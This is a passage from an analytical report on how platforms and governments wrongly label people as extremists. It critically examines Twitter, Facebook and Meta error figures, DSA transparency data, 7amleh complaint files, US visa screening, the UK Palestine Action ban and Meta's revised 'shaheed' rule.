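where p is the probability that the account is extremist, H is the harm of leaving an extremist online, and W is the harm of suspending an innocent user. This means acting whenever p is above W / (W + H). If a platform considers a wrongful suspension one ninth as bad as a missed extremist, it will act at any probability above 10%. If it considers a wrongful suspension nine times as bad, it will wait for 90%. An account with a probability of 50% would disappear under the first policy and survive under the second, although the software gave it the same score.

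By the employee's reasoning, W was low for an Arabic broadcaster and high for a Republican politician. He was presumably thinking of acceptance by a Western society, where few people would have noticed a missing Arabic news account. Treating the two differently may have been politically realistic, but it had nothing to do with which was more likely to be extremist.

White supremacists were also harder for the software to identify than Islamic State supporters. J. M. Berger, whose definition of extremism appeared in earlier experiments, told Motherboard that Islamic State's obsessive branding, tight networks and small numbers had made it easier to target without affecting other users. He said white nationalists had inconsistent branding, looser networks and many sympathisers, and that a very large number of them called themselves avid Trump supporters. Islamic State's indicators therefore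 had a higher diagnostic value than those of white nationalists. Twitter said it relied on its own technology for terrorist content but combined software with human review where context mattered more.

Nobody outside Twitter could check whether the software would have flagged Republicans. The employee gave Motherboard no test results, and the outside experts who agreed with him based their view on what white nationalists and politicians post. Twitter supplied only one figure, that automated tools had led to 91% of its terrorism-related suspensions over six months in 2018. This figure doesn't measure how many of the suspended users were innocent. Twitter did ban some innocent accounts, including ones belonging to the hacker collective Anonymous that had been reporting Islamic State supporters to it.

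### Facebook's 77% figure

Much better documentation came out of Facebook two years later, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies, which a group of news organisations including the Associated Press (AP) then read. The best-known figure in the documents is that Facebook wrongly treated inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time.

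Accounts differ on whether human reviewers or algorithms made the mistakes. AP's full story, published in Dawn as *How Facebook's language gaps muzzle political speech* (2021), attributes them to outsourced reviewers, mostly Moroccans, who were confused by Arabic's 30-odd dialects. A shorter version, MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, also attributes the 77% to moderators. But York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, attribute the error to Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content.

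AP's reading deserves more weight, because its reporters had the documents and the passage around the figure is about reviewers' language skills. Still, AP paraphrased the sentence instead of quoting it, and its two stories come from the same reporting, so they count as one source. The figure more likely refers to human reviewers than to software, but confirming that would require the original wording.

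It is also unclear whether 77% is the share of harmless posts that reviewers wrongly flagged or the share of their flags that were wrong. The first, a false positive rate, is the natural reading of AP's wording. If reviewers see 1,000 Arabic posts, of which 900 are harmless, a false positive rate of 77% means that they wrongly flag 693. If they instead flag 100 posts and 77% of those flags are wrong, they wrongly flag 77, a false positive rate of under 9%. A false positive rate of 77% can't apply to all Arabic posts, because Facebook would have removed most of what its Arabic-speaking users wrote. The sample must have consisted of posts that users or software had already picked out. AP doesn't give its size or date, or explain who decided that the posts were inoffensive.

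The documents also describe a case in which reviewers wrongly flagged 90% of a set of posts in Egyptian dialect. The Casablanca office had claimed in a survey that it could handle every dialect, but Facebook's staff considered this false. Facebook also found that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed, although people who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't. An employee wrote that relying too heavily on AI filters in the Arab world had led to "a lot of false positives and a media backlash".

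Facebook made the opposite error in India. Its researchers found that users linked to the governing party had set up multiple accounts to spread anti-Muslim content, much of which the company had never flagged or acted on because its moderators and filters did not cover Hindi and Bengali well enough. A single global error rate would average these two failures together.

Facebook told AP that over the previous two years it had hired more staff who knew local dialects and topics, and that it had more work to do on Arabic.

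### A mosque's name and an audit

In May 2021, during an 11-day war in Gaza, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa. Al-Aqsa, a mosque in Jerusalem, is Islam's third-holiest site and was a flashpoint of the conflict. Facebook, which owns Instagram, apologised and said its algorithms had mistaken the name for that of the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, an armed offshoot of the Palestinian party Fatah.

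The brigade's supporters may well have used the hashtag, but so did many people writing about the mosque, and a platform that matches part of a group's name will catch both. Requiring the full name would have avoided the mistake but missed supporters who shorten it. According to Dawn, many Palestinians adapted by avoiding everyday Arabic words such as those for "prisoner" and "martyr" (usually "shaheed"), and some wrote in an old form of Arabic script without dots, which got past Instagram's filters.

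Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to study its conduct in May 2021, when the company was still called Facebook. The Intercept obtained the study in 2022, before its publication. BSR concluded that Meta's actions had harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and right to non-discrimination through "unintentional bias".

The audit traces the bias to several steps in the process. Meta had a machine-learning classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew, so software searched Arabic posts for violations much more thoroughly than Hebrew ones. Enforcement would have been unequal even if the Arabic classifier had made no mistakes. BSR thought the classifier probably made more mistakes in Palestinian Arabic, because the dialect is less common and because reviewers who lacked the language skills to judge it had labeled the training data.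 If so, it matters less whether the 77% describes people or software, since a classifier trained on those reviewers' decisions would learn their errors.

Meta may not have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. When it wrongly removed posts, the users received false strikes that made their later posts less visible. Penalties for breaking the dangerous-organisations policy were also unusually steep. BSR noted that Palestinians were more likely to break that policy, even when Meta applied it correctly, because Hamas governs Gaza and many political candidates belong to designated groups. People in Gaza therefore faced a risk that Israelis didn't when they mentioned their own government.

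According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), some of its reviewers have a list-based tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations for the region. The tool should help a reviewer who doesn't know a local group, but highlighting a group's name in a news report could also make the report look like support for the group.

BSR had access that no outsider has, including internal data, support tickets and Meta's staff. It found more wrongful removals of Arabic content per user, not just more removals. But the passages The Intercept quotes give no error rates, and readers can't rerun the analysis. In its reply, Meta committed to implementing or considering parts of 20 of BSR's 21 recommendations, one of which was a Hebrew classifier. In a footnote, it warned against treating the reply as agreement with any of the findings.

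### Meta's newer AI

In March 2026, Meta announced plans to move to more advanced AI and rely less on outside contractors. The new tools build on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta expects them to work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and to recognize regional code words and slang. If they do, they would fix some of the failures that BSR described.

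The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising the Financial Times, reports that language models replaced roughly half of all human moderation requests in 2025, and that Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Meta trained the models on past decisions by human reviewers.

In November, employees told The Guardian that the change had gone badly. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary of that report, describes "skeleton teams" after layoffs and software that removes legitimate posts because it misses nuance, especially outside English. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, about six times the rate in 2025, when it recorded 210 in the whole year. The count depends on how many people know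 of the group and report to it. The employees see the systems up close, but they gave no error rates and have reason to resent a programme that eliminated their colleagues' jobs.

*Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that, in the latest tests, its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations. These were internal tests, as heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* also reports, citing the Financial Times.

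Meta has only partly disclosed how it measured this. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing the AI's decisions with those of Meta's most experienced reviewers before deployment. If the November figure comes from the same procedure, a "mistake" is a disagreement with those reviewers. That standard is sensible for most content but weaker for political speech in a dialect the reviewers don't know well, since software that makes the same errors they do would be scored as correct.

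The meaning of "13% fewer" also depends on which mistakes Meta counted. The human results in this table are invented, and the AI columns apply Meta's two percentages to them.

| | Human reviewers | AI, counting only wrongful removals as mistakes | AI, counting missed violations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 900 | 990 | 990 |
| Violations missed | 300 | 210 | 210 |
| Wrongful removals | 100 | 87 | 138 |
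| Precision | 90.0% | 91.9% | 87.8% |

On the first reading, fewer people lose harmless posts. On the second, the AI makes 348 mistakes instead of 400, but only because it misses fewer posts that should be removed, and wrongful removals rise by 38%. Meta's wording fits the first reading better but doesn't rule out the second.

The 13% figure is an average over policies. In March, Meta published early results for scams, adult sexual solicitation and impersonation. For solicitation, the AI found twice as many violations while cutting mistakes by more than 60%. Meta published no such result for terrorism or organised hate. An AI could be far better than people at spotting solicitation but worse at telling a report about Hamas from praise for it, and still come out 13% ahead on average.

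The Oversight Board's co-chairs had asked for more detail soon after the March announcement. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, welcomed the potential to reduce wrongful removals but urged Meta to publish its test results across different cultures and conflict zones. The safeguard Meta stressed most was that people make the final decision on appeals against account closures, but this is also in dispute. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that users could often appeal a wrongful ban only through more AI.

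### Published error rates

Meta began publishing a global measure of its enforcement mistakes in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Going by the definition that Social Media Today quotes, this measure, called enforcement precision, is the share of removals that were correct. At the end of the first half of 2026 it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so by Meta's own estimate roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake.

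Meta also reports that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content, which is compatible with a much higher error rate among removals. If users write 100,000 posts and Meta removes 900, 81 of them by mistake, then 9% of the removals are wrong, but only 0.08% of all posts are wrongly removed. The second figure is small mainly because Meta leaves most posts up. The number of mistakes can also rise quickly, as it did for a brief period in late 2025, when Meta disclosed that a bug had more than doubled false positives.

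Neither number is much use for judging how Meta treats alleged extremists, because they account for a small share of removals. On Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025, 46% of removals of posts and other user content were for spam, and 2% were under the dangerous-organisations policy. Even if 40% of the removals under that policy had been wrong, they would have lowered overall precision by less than one percentage point. For terrorism and organised hate, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers how common violations are, how much content Meta acted on, how much it found before users reported it, how much users appealed and how much Meta restored, but it gives no separate precision figure.

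The EU's Digital Services Act, or DSA, goes further. It requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains, along with the complaints they receive. The complaint figures allow an estimate by policy. These are Facebook's for the EU from January to June 2025:

| Policy | Removed | Removed by automation | Complaints | Restored after complaint | Restored, share of complaints | Restored, share of removals |
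|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous individuals and organisations | 511,211 | 71% | 86,075 | 35,083 | 41% | 6.9% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 120,055 | 19,443 | 16% | 2.8% |
| All policies | 23,800,120 | 81% | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% | 3.3% |

Users who complained about a removal under the dangerous-organisations policy got their content back more than three times as often as those who complained about a hateful-conduct removal. Enforcement of the dangerous-organisations policy is also more automated than enforcement of the hateful-conduct and bullying policies. Adult nudity enforcement is more automated still, and half of complaints about it succeed, compared with 17% for bullying, where enforcement is hardly automated. But automation needn't be the cause. A rule that depends on whether someone is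 reporting on a group or supporting it may produce more mistakes, whether people or software apply it.

The true error rate for the policy probably lies between the last two percentages in its row. If every user with a good case complained, about 7% of removals were mistakes. If the users who didn't complain had equally good cases, 41% were, but people who know they broke a rule are presumably less likely to complain. Both figures assume that Meta decided the complaints correctly, though it decided half of all complaints from affected users on Facebook and Instagram within 54 minutes. The totals also include criminal organisations, and some restored posts date from earlier periods. Facebook does not split restored content by who removed it, so the estimate covers removals by human reviewers as well as software.

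For closed Facebook accounts, the EU report gives separate figures only for fraud and "account integrity". Subtracting those leaves about 2.1 million closures for all other reasons combined, which would include any for supporting a designated group. Owners of these 2.1 million accounts made 843,511 complaints, and Meta restored 261,885 accounts, or 31% of the number of complaints.

According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok's 2026 DSA report shows that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions were later confirmed as accurate. If automated systems made 93.8% of the 112 million removals in the report, or about 105 million, a 2.4% error rate would mean about 2.5 million mistakes. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy a year earlier, but the newer report counts comments for the first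 time, so the two figures don't show that its software got worse. Both figures cover all violating content, from regulated goods to sexual material, so neither can be read as an accuracy rate for extremism.

Rates like these depend on how a platform confirms a decision. If every Facebook removal in the EU that Meta didn't reverse counted as accurate, the accuracy rate across all policies would be 96.7%, yet the number of items Meta restored was more than a third of the number users complained about. Across all platforms, users have appealed 165 million decisions since the DSA took effect, and the companies have reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. The 2026 reports are the first on a common template, which the Commission expects will make it easy to compare how many decisions different platforms take. Comparing their error rates would also require platforms to check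 decisions in the same way, ideally on a random sample that includes removals nobody appealed.

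## Complaints, appeals and court cases

Complaint files and court records can show what a person wrote, how the label "extremist" harmed them and whether anybody corrected it. They don't show how common mistakes are, because they leave out the ones nobody contested.

Suppose a platform wrongly removes 1,000 posts by supporters of each of two movements. One movement has an organisation that collects complaints, and its supporters complain about 10% of the removals. The other movement's supporters complain about 1%. There would be 100 complaints from one side and 10 from the other, although the platform treated both equally.

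In October and November 2023, Human Rights Watch publicly asked for cases of online censorship of any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine. Of the 1,050 cases it reviewed, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestinians and one involved support for Israel. Some of that gap is probably real, since the audit that Meta commissioned also found more wrongful removals of Arabic content per user. But people who expected sympathy from Human Rights Watch may have been more likely to reply, which makes the gap hard to interpret.

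7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation, recorded 307 violations across all platforms in May 2026 and 114 in June. In its *Quarterly Report April* (2026), 7amleh cautions that the decrease may reflect a change in how often users reported problems.

### Five years of complaints to 7amleh

In *The Platformicide of Palestine*, Cristiano (2026) analysed 3,520 complaints about Facebook and Instagram that users sent to 7amleh between January 2021 and December 2025. Cristiano works at Utrecht University, and 7amleh collected the data and published the report in June. In 620 cases, a screenshot showed both Meta's decision and the post behind it. Another 1,809 had a screenshot of the decision alone, and 1,091 had none. More than four fifths of the complaints therefore lack the post, which a reader would need to judge the label.

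Kishtwari (2026) reported in *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* that researchers could identify the rule involved in 1,144 cases. Meta told users about a violation in all of these cases, but the researchers had inferred the rule in many of them. The dangerous-organisations policy accounted for 654 cases (57%). The share was higher for journalists, at 128 of 180 cases (71%).

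Meta reversed 102 of the 654 decisions under its dangerous-organisations policy, or 15.6%. It reversed about 29% of the other cases in 7amleh's file, and 926 of all 3,520. On Facebook in the EU, the number of items restored under the same policy in early 2025 was 41% of the number of complaints. The rate in 7amleh's file may be lower partly because Meta often didn't answer. 7amleh belongs to Meta's Trusted Partner programme, which lets selected organisations escalate cases to the company. It appealed 2,828 of the 3,520 cases, and Meta didn't reply to 1,355 of these appeals.

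Where Meta gave a clear verdict, it upheld its decision in 664 cases and admitted a wrongful removal or restriction in 314, about a third of these verdicts. But the figures cover every policy, from terrorism to copyright, and only people who felt wronged had complained.

Of the 465 complaints from media outlets, only 102 had a confirmed link to the dangerous-organisations policy. The report nevertheless describes all 465 as cases under that policy when it states that only 20 had sufficient grounds. Several totals also differ slightly between the report's tables and its summary.

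### What the errors looked like

Many of the posts that 7amleh documents were news reports. Meta barred a journalist from livestreaming for 90 days for posting a sentence from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz about the death of the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar. It removed two posts by Ramallah News, a Palestinian outlet, one quoting Iran's president and the other about a demonstration in Yemen, and restored both after 7amleh appealed. Meta also gave a Jordanian newspaper a warning over a post about stalled ceasefire talks, but later withdrew the warning. These posts mentioned or quoted designated groups and their allies without praising them. The laboratory tests found the same confusion between use and mention.

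The word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr", caused a different error. Meta had long treated it as praise when people applied it to a designated individual. But Palestinians use it for almost anyone who dies in the conflict, so the word alone is weak evidence of support for an armed group. Meta removed one man's post mourning his mother, whom an Israeli strike had killed. It also removed another user's farewell to Sameh Aqtash, a villager with no known ties to any designated group, who was shot near his home after returning from earthquake relief work in Turkey.

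Only 17 cases in the file concern the word, and the researchers judged that Meta had been wrong in 12 of them. In July 2024, following advice from the Oversight Board, Meta stopped removing the word automatically when it appeared without other signs of praise or violence. The file contains no cases about the word from then until the end of 2025. At the earlier rate of about five a year, there would have been roughly seven, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance if people kept reporting as before. This is modest evidence that a platform can correct an outdated indicator without giving up the rest of a policy.

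People who are wrongly labelled often lose more than a post. Of all 3,520 cases, 34% were suspensions and 25% were takedowns of individual posts. Activists, journalists and media outlets accounted for 46% of the suspensions. Even a successful appeal can come too late for a news outlet, because a report on ceasefire talks may be out of date by the time it is restored.

### Did Meta become less accurate?

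Cristiano concludes that moderation became more error-prone after the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. In the cases that 7amleh appealed, Meta admitted 14 wrongful removals before that date and 248 afterwards. Meta had also announced a lower threshold for its software to stop recommending posts that might break a rule, which would limit the reach of a larger number of harmless posts.

The admissions exaggerate the change, however, because Meta also answered more appeals, leaving 32% without a reply after the attack, compared with 59% before. The report's comparison of restorations, 17 before and 330 after, also leaves out about 580 restored cases in which Meta's reply was unclear or absent. Admissions would have risen without any change in accuracy if Meta had simply become more willing to explain its reversals.

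The researchers' own assessments suggest a smaller change. Among the cases with a reply from Meta that they felt able to assess, they called 78% unfair before the attack and 90% after it. That may still be a real decline in accuracy, but the researchers worked with the organisation that had brought the appeals, and they could not assess most of the earlier cases.

The University of Edinburgh's *Walid Magdy finds that deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict broke no rules* (2025) describes a more independent check on deleted posts. The peer-reviewed study behind it found a gap between Facebook's enforcement and what users from marginalised regions consider fair. These users understand the language and context better than a distant reviewer, but their idea of fairness may differ from Meta's rules.

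The report describes the suppression as intentional, but the file can't establish intent. It doesn't show what proportion of Palestinian posts Meta wrongly removed, or whether other users fared better. Cristiano acknowledges that the cases are not a random sample and that a comparison with other content is impossible without Meta's data. Most cases also don't show whether software or a person made the decision. Novara Media, which published Kishtwari's article in August, asked Meta for comment but printed no response.

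### Failed appeals and other movements

A wrong label can survive an appeal, so a failed appeal doesn't prove that the label was correct. Constantin describes account bans from 2026 in which Meta's appeal process failed people whose accounts carried damaging labels. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. Identity documents and a complaint to a federal agency didn't help, and Meta acted only after The New York Times intervened. The other bans concerned fraud and copyright, so none of these cases shows how often Meta wrongly labels people as extremists.

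In 2021 the Oversight Board considered an Instagram post that invited discussion of the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, the jailed founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). Instagram's parent company had removed the post as support for a dangerous individual and rejected the user's appeal. The company discovered only after the Board took up the case that it had mislaid an internal rule allowing people to discuss the conditions in which designated individuals are held. The rule had been missing for three years, during which reviewers who followed their instructions could have removed lawful human rights advocacy.

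On the political right, the best-known case under the policy is Donald Trump's. During the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Trump posted messages telling the rioters to go home, but also calling them "very special" and saying they were loved. Facebook removed the posts for praising people engaged in violence and suspended his account indefinitely. In May 2021 the Oversight Board agreed that the posts had broken the rule, but it objected to the penalty because Facebook's rules didn't provide for indefinite suspensions. Facebook then set the suspension at two years. Most of what a president says is mainstream speech, but that didn't make Facebook's labelling of these posts a false positive.

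Neither case came from a classifier's test results, and neither shows how many similar posts were removed without a hearing. The Board chooses very few cases, partly for their importance, so its reversals can't be used to estimate an error rate.

### Foreign students in the United States

Governments can also label people based on their posts, with more serious consequences. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was launching a programme called "Catch and Revoke". It would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Officials said they were looking for expressions of sympathy after Hamas's October 2023 attack. They were also checking arrest records, news reports of protests, and lawsuits in which Jewish students had complained about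 foreign nationals.

This describes the software's purpose but gives very little detail about how it works. The department does not appear to have published the model, the wording that counts as support, the threshold or any error rate. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a keyword search to a language model that reads each account. The difference matters because a student who mourns civilians in Gaza and one who praises Hamas will use many of the same words.

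A court case has produced better evidence about how the government chose people. The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued over the deportation policy. At the trial in Boston in July 2025, a senior official at Homeland Security Investigations testified that analysts had reviewed more than 5,000 names. Most came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hostility to Israel or Jews. The analysts produced reports on roughly 100 to 200 people. The main filter at this stage was an activist group's list, so the group's judgements would affect the results however well any software performed.

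In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by targeting non-citizens for lawful pro-Palestinian advocacy. The ruling concerned the policy, not the software's accuracy. If a government counts lawful advocacy as support for terrorism, software can apply that definition correctly and still flag people for protected speech.

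In March 2025 immigration officers arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, after the State Department revoked her visa. She had co-written an article in a student newspaper criticising the university's response to calls for action over Gaza. She spent about six weeks in detention before a federal judge ordered her release. An error rate that is tolerable for removing posts would be far too high for revoking visas, because a person wrongly flagged can lose their liberty and their degree.

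### When the law changes the label

The British government's ban on Palestine Action shows how the correct label for a post can change while its words stay the same. The group carries out direct action against targets it links to Israel. Hartog (2026), in *UK appeals court upholds ban on Palestine Action as a terrorist organization*, reports that the ban began in July 2025, after activists from the group broke into an air force base and damaged two planes. The ban made it a crime to invite support for the group.

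| Date | Decision | A post inviting support for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2025 | No ban | No offence of supporting a banned group |
| July 2025 | The government bans the group | An offence |
| February 2026 | The High Court finds the ban unlawful | In dispute, as the government plans to appeal |
| June 2026 | The Court of Appeal finds the ban lawful | An offence |
| November 2026 | The Supreme Court hears a further appeal and reserves judgment | An offence unless the ban falls |

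A classifier trained on British posts from spring 2025 would have learnt that support for the group was harmless. A few months later, after the ban, those labels would have been out of date, and any false positive rate or recall measured against them would have been wrong. If the Supreme Court quashes the ban, the correct labels will change again. A platform therefore needs to store the date and jurisdiction with each training label. It also needs to record more than the word "terrorism" for each moderation decision, so that it can find old decisions, restore posts and withdraw strikes.

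The dispute over the Palestine Action ban is partly about how much of a group's conduct has to be violent. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026), lawyers for the group's co-founder, Huda Ammori, told the court that the authorities had assessed only three of its 385 actions over five years as terrorism. The Home Office, the interior ministry, replied that serious damage to property can be terrorism even when nobody intends to endanger life. Two Jewish organisations argued that activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses, but another Jewish group called this a misrepresentation. A system that averaged the group's behaviour would probably give it a low score, while a rule triggered by any serious act would label it terrorist.

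Police have arrested more than 3,000 people since the ban on Palestine Action began, and The Jewish Chronicle's *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead* (2026) reported in June that prosecutions would proceed after the Court of Appeal's ruling. Most of these arrests followed protests, so they aren't evidence of what moderation software does.

The online risk extends to people who support Palestinians but not the banned group. The group's name is two ordinary words, so software could confuse a call for action on Palestine with support for Palestine Action, as Instagram confused a mosque with an armed brigade. Good Law Project's *Palestine Action ban could unlock a new era of censorship* argues that Britain's Online Safety Act makes this more likely. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its global turnover for failing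 to comply, but there is no comparable fine for removing a lawful post.

If the threat of a fine makes a missed violation seem 99 times as bad to the company as a wrongful removal, the formula used for Twitter's trade-off implies that it will remove any post with more than a 1% chance of being illegal. The 99 is an invented figure, and a single post is unlikely to bring a fine, but the incentive still pushes companies towards removing more posts, as Good Law Project describes.

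There is much less evidence that this has happened. Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, warned in *Implementation of Palestine Action Proscription on Social Media*, an open letter to Ofcom and four technology companies in August 2025, that platforms might remove or hide lawful posts. The group then met Ofcom, but its *Palestine Action ruling* says it learnt little about how platforms would protect legal content. After the High Court's ruling, it wrote again in *High Court ruling on Palestine Action ban and online censorship* (2026), asking the regulator to give platforms immediate guidance while the appeal was pending. These warnings are reasonable predictions, but they do not show how many lawful posts automated systems removed because of the ban.

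Such a count may be hard to obtain in Britain. Arab News' *Pro-Palestine online content in UK risks censorship, rights groups warn* notes that UK users have no equivalent of the EU's mechanism for challenging removals, and that the signatories of the August letter asked for one. Users can still complain to the platform, but if it rejects their appeal, no independent body records the case, so a wrongful removal can leave no trace outside the company.

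## Trials of safeguards

A safeguard against misflagging should prevent wrongful flags without letting through many more real extremists, so a trial has to measure both errors. Meta's new rule for the word "shaheed" ("martyr") has the fullest public record of any such safeguard.

### The "shaheed" rule

Meta (2023) estimated that "shaheed" caused more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The company relied on the impressions of its policy experts and reviewers because it hadn't run a statistical analysis of single words. It had analysed posts from two months in the winter of 2021–22, in which posts containing the word made up the largest category of removals under the dangerous-organisations policy.

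Until 2024, Meta presumed that calling a designated dangerous individual "shaheed" was praise. It removed such posts and gave a severe strike for each, even if they were news reporting, neutral discussion or condemnation, which its policy usually allowed. People could still use the word for anyone not on Meta's list, and news outlets could quote someone else's use of it. But reporters in Pakistan use the word in their own voice for people whose violence they don't support, and Meta removed such reports. It would also have removed a complaint about the state of a road named after a designated "shaheed", an example in the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*.

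Meta began to review the rule in 2020 and consulted 44 outside experts and organisations, but it could not settle on a replacement. In February 2023 it put three options to the Board:

- Keep removing every post that calls a designated person "shaheed".
- Allow the word only in posts that fit an exception, such as news reporting, and that contain no other praise or signal of violence.
- Allow the word in any post that contains no other praise or support and no signal of violence.

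Meta's list of signals had six entries. In March 2024 the Board recommended a version of the third option with a shorter list. Under this version, Meta removes a post that calls a designated person "shaheed" if the post also contains at least one of three signals of violence:

- an image of a weapon
- a statement that someone intends to carry or use a weapon, or a call to do so
- a reference to an event that Meta has designated, such as a terrorist attack

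The Board left out military language and references to arson, looting or other damage to property because they were too broad. It left out calls for violence against people because another policy already bans them. It kept the exceptions, so a news report can show a designated person holding a rifle. Meta still removes posts that break other rules, for instance by celebrating an attack.

| Post calling a designated person "shaheed" | Old rule | New rule |
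|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a road named after him | Removed | Stays |
| Tribute with no weapon and no mention of an attack | Removed | Stays |
| News report with a photo of him holding a rifle | Removed | Stays, if the reviewer recognises it as news |
| Tribute with the same photo | Removed | Removed |
| Post celebrating an attack he led | Removed | Removed |

The Board rejected the second option partly because reviewers and software would first have had to decide whether a post was news, debate or condemnation. That was likely to require much more human review and cause many more mistakes.

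A minority of the Board preferred the old rule or the second option. Some argued that terrorist organisations use the word to glorify attackers, and that this can help them recruit. Others preferred to be cautious because there was too little data on the harm the word does or on how often the rule caught harmless posts. The majority had no better data but considered the damage to ordinary speech much more tangible than the possible harm from the word.

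### What Meta and the Board measured

After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Board commissioned a check of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word. Only two supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties in Gaza and didn't mention any designated person or group. This suggests that the word alone is a very weak indicator of extremism. However, the sample contained only posts that were still online, so it missed any praise of Hamas that Meta had already removed. The check also doesn't measure the old rule's accuracy, because that rule applied only to posts about designated people.

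Meta ran its own test between May and July 2024. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* (2024), its policy and enforcement teams applied the new guidance to real posts from countries where people often use the word. They wanted to see what would stay up if Meta used three signals instead of six. Meta concluded that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately, and on 2 July it committed to adopting the Board's rule in full. It did not publish the sample size, or how many harmless posts the new rule would still remove and how many extremist posts it would miss.

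The Oversight Board's data team later counted posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. According to the Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025), the daily number was 19.5% higher in October 2024 to April 2025 than in March to August 2024. The dates suggest that the new rule reached users around September, two months after Meta's announcement. If the 31,498 posts in the sample cover every day of both periods, the number rose from about 72 a day to about 86. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) repeats the percentage but adds no measurements.

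Some of the increase probably had other causes. Israel killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, in late September 2024 and Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, in October, so people had more occasion to use the word. The Board's report doesn't compare the word with a similar one whose rule hadn't changed, which would have helped isolate the effect of the new rule. It also doesn't divide the additional posts into mourning, news and praise of attackers, so readers can't tell from the figure whether Meta now misses more extremist posts. The disappearance of the word from 7amleh's complaints file is further evidence that wrongful removals fell, but it doesn't measure missed extremist posts either.

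The Board also asked Meta to publish the precision and recall of the classifiers it uses for this policy, so that people could compare them across languages or regions. Meta replied that it would keep assessing its classifiers but that "we do not intend to collect and share this data".

### Objections from both sides

CyberWell, a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, wanted Meta to keep the old rule and enforce it better. Its *Shaheed* (2024) describes 300 Facebook posts that contained the word and were highly likely to be antisemitic. Some praised designated people and had stayed online although the old rule banned such posts. A later search found a group with 3,500 followers that commemorated members of Hezbollah, and posts praising Saleh al-Arouri, a founder of Hamas's military wing.

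These examples show that the old rule missed extremist posts while also removing news reports. They don't show how many it missed, because CyberWell searched for posts that were likely to be antisemitic. Some of these posts would probably break the new rule too, such as those using a common template for Hezbollah's dead that includes the group's emblem. A plain tribute to al-Arouri, with no weapon and no mention of an attack, might now stay up. This is the main drawback of the change, and Meta hasn't published an estimate of how many such posts there are.

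CyberWell also argues that the policy doesn't cover attackers who act alone, and gives the example of a post celebrating a man who stabbed Israeli civilians at a petrol station in March 2024. This is only partly right, because Meta designates the perpetrators of attacks it has designated as violent events, whether or not they belonged to a group. The gap therefore exists for attacks that Meta has not designated, and outsiders can't check which those are.

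Members of the Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, objected from the opposite side. Ahmad, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Comment on Meta’s Approach to the Term “Shaheed”*, argued that Meta should stop using the word as a signal at all, because each of Meta's three options would probably remove too much. They expected automated systems to learn to treat the word, or a common name on Meta's list, as evidence of a violation. They also expected human reviewers to tend to remove posts when they couldn't identify the person mentioned. Their objection came a year before the Board published its version, but it still applies because the new rule depends on recognising who is on the list. News from a war zone also often features weapons, so a reviewer who overlooks the exception for reporting would still remove a lot of journalism.

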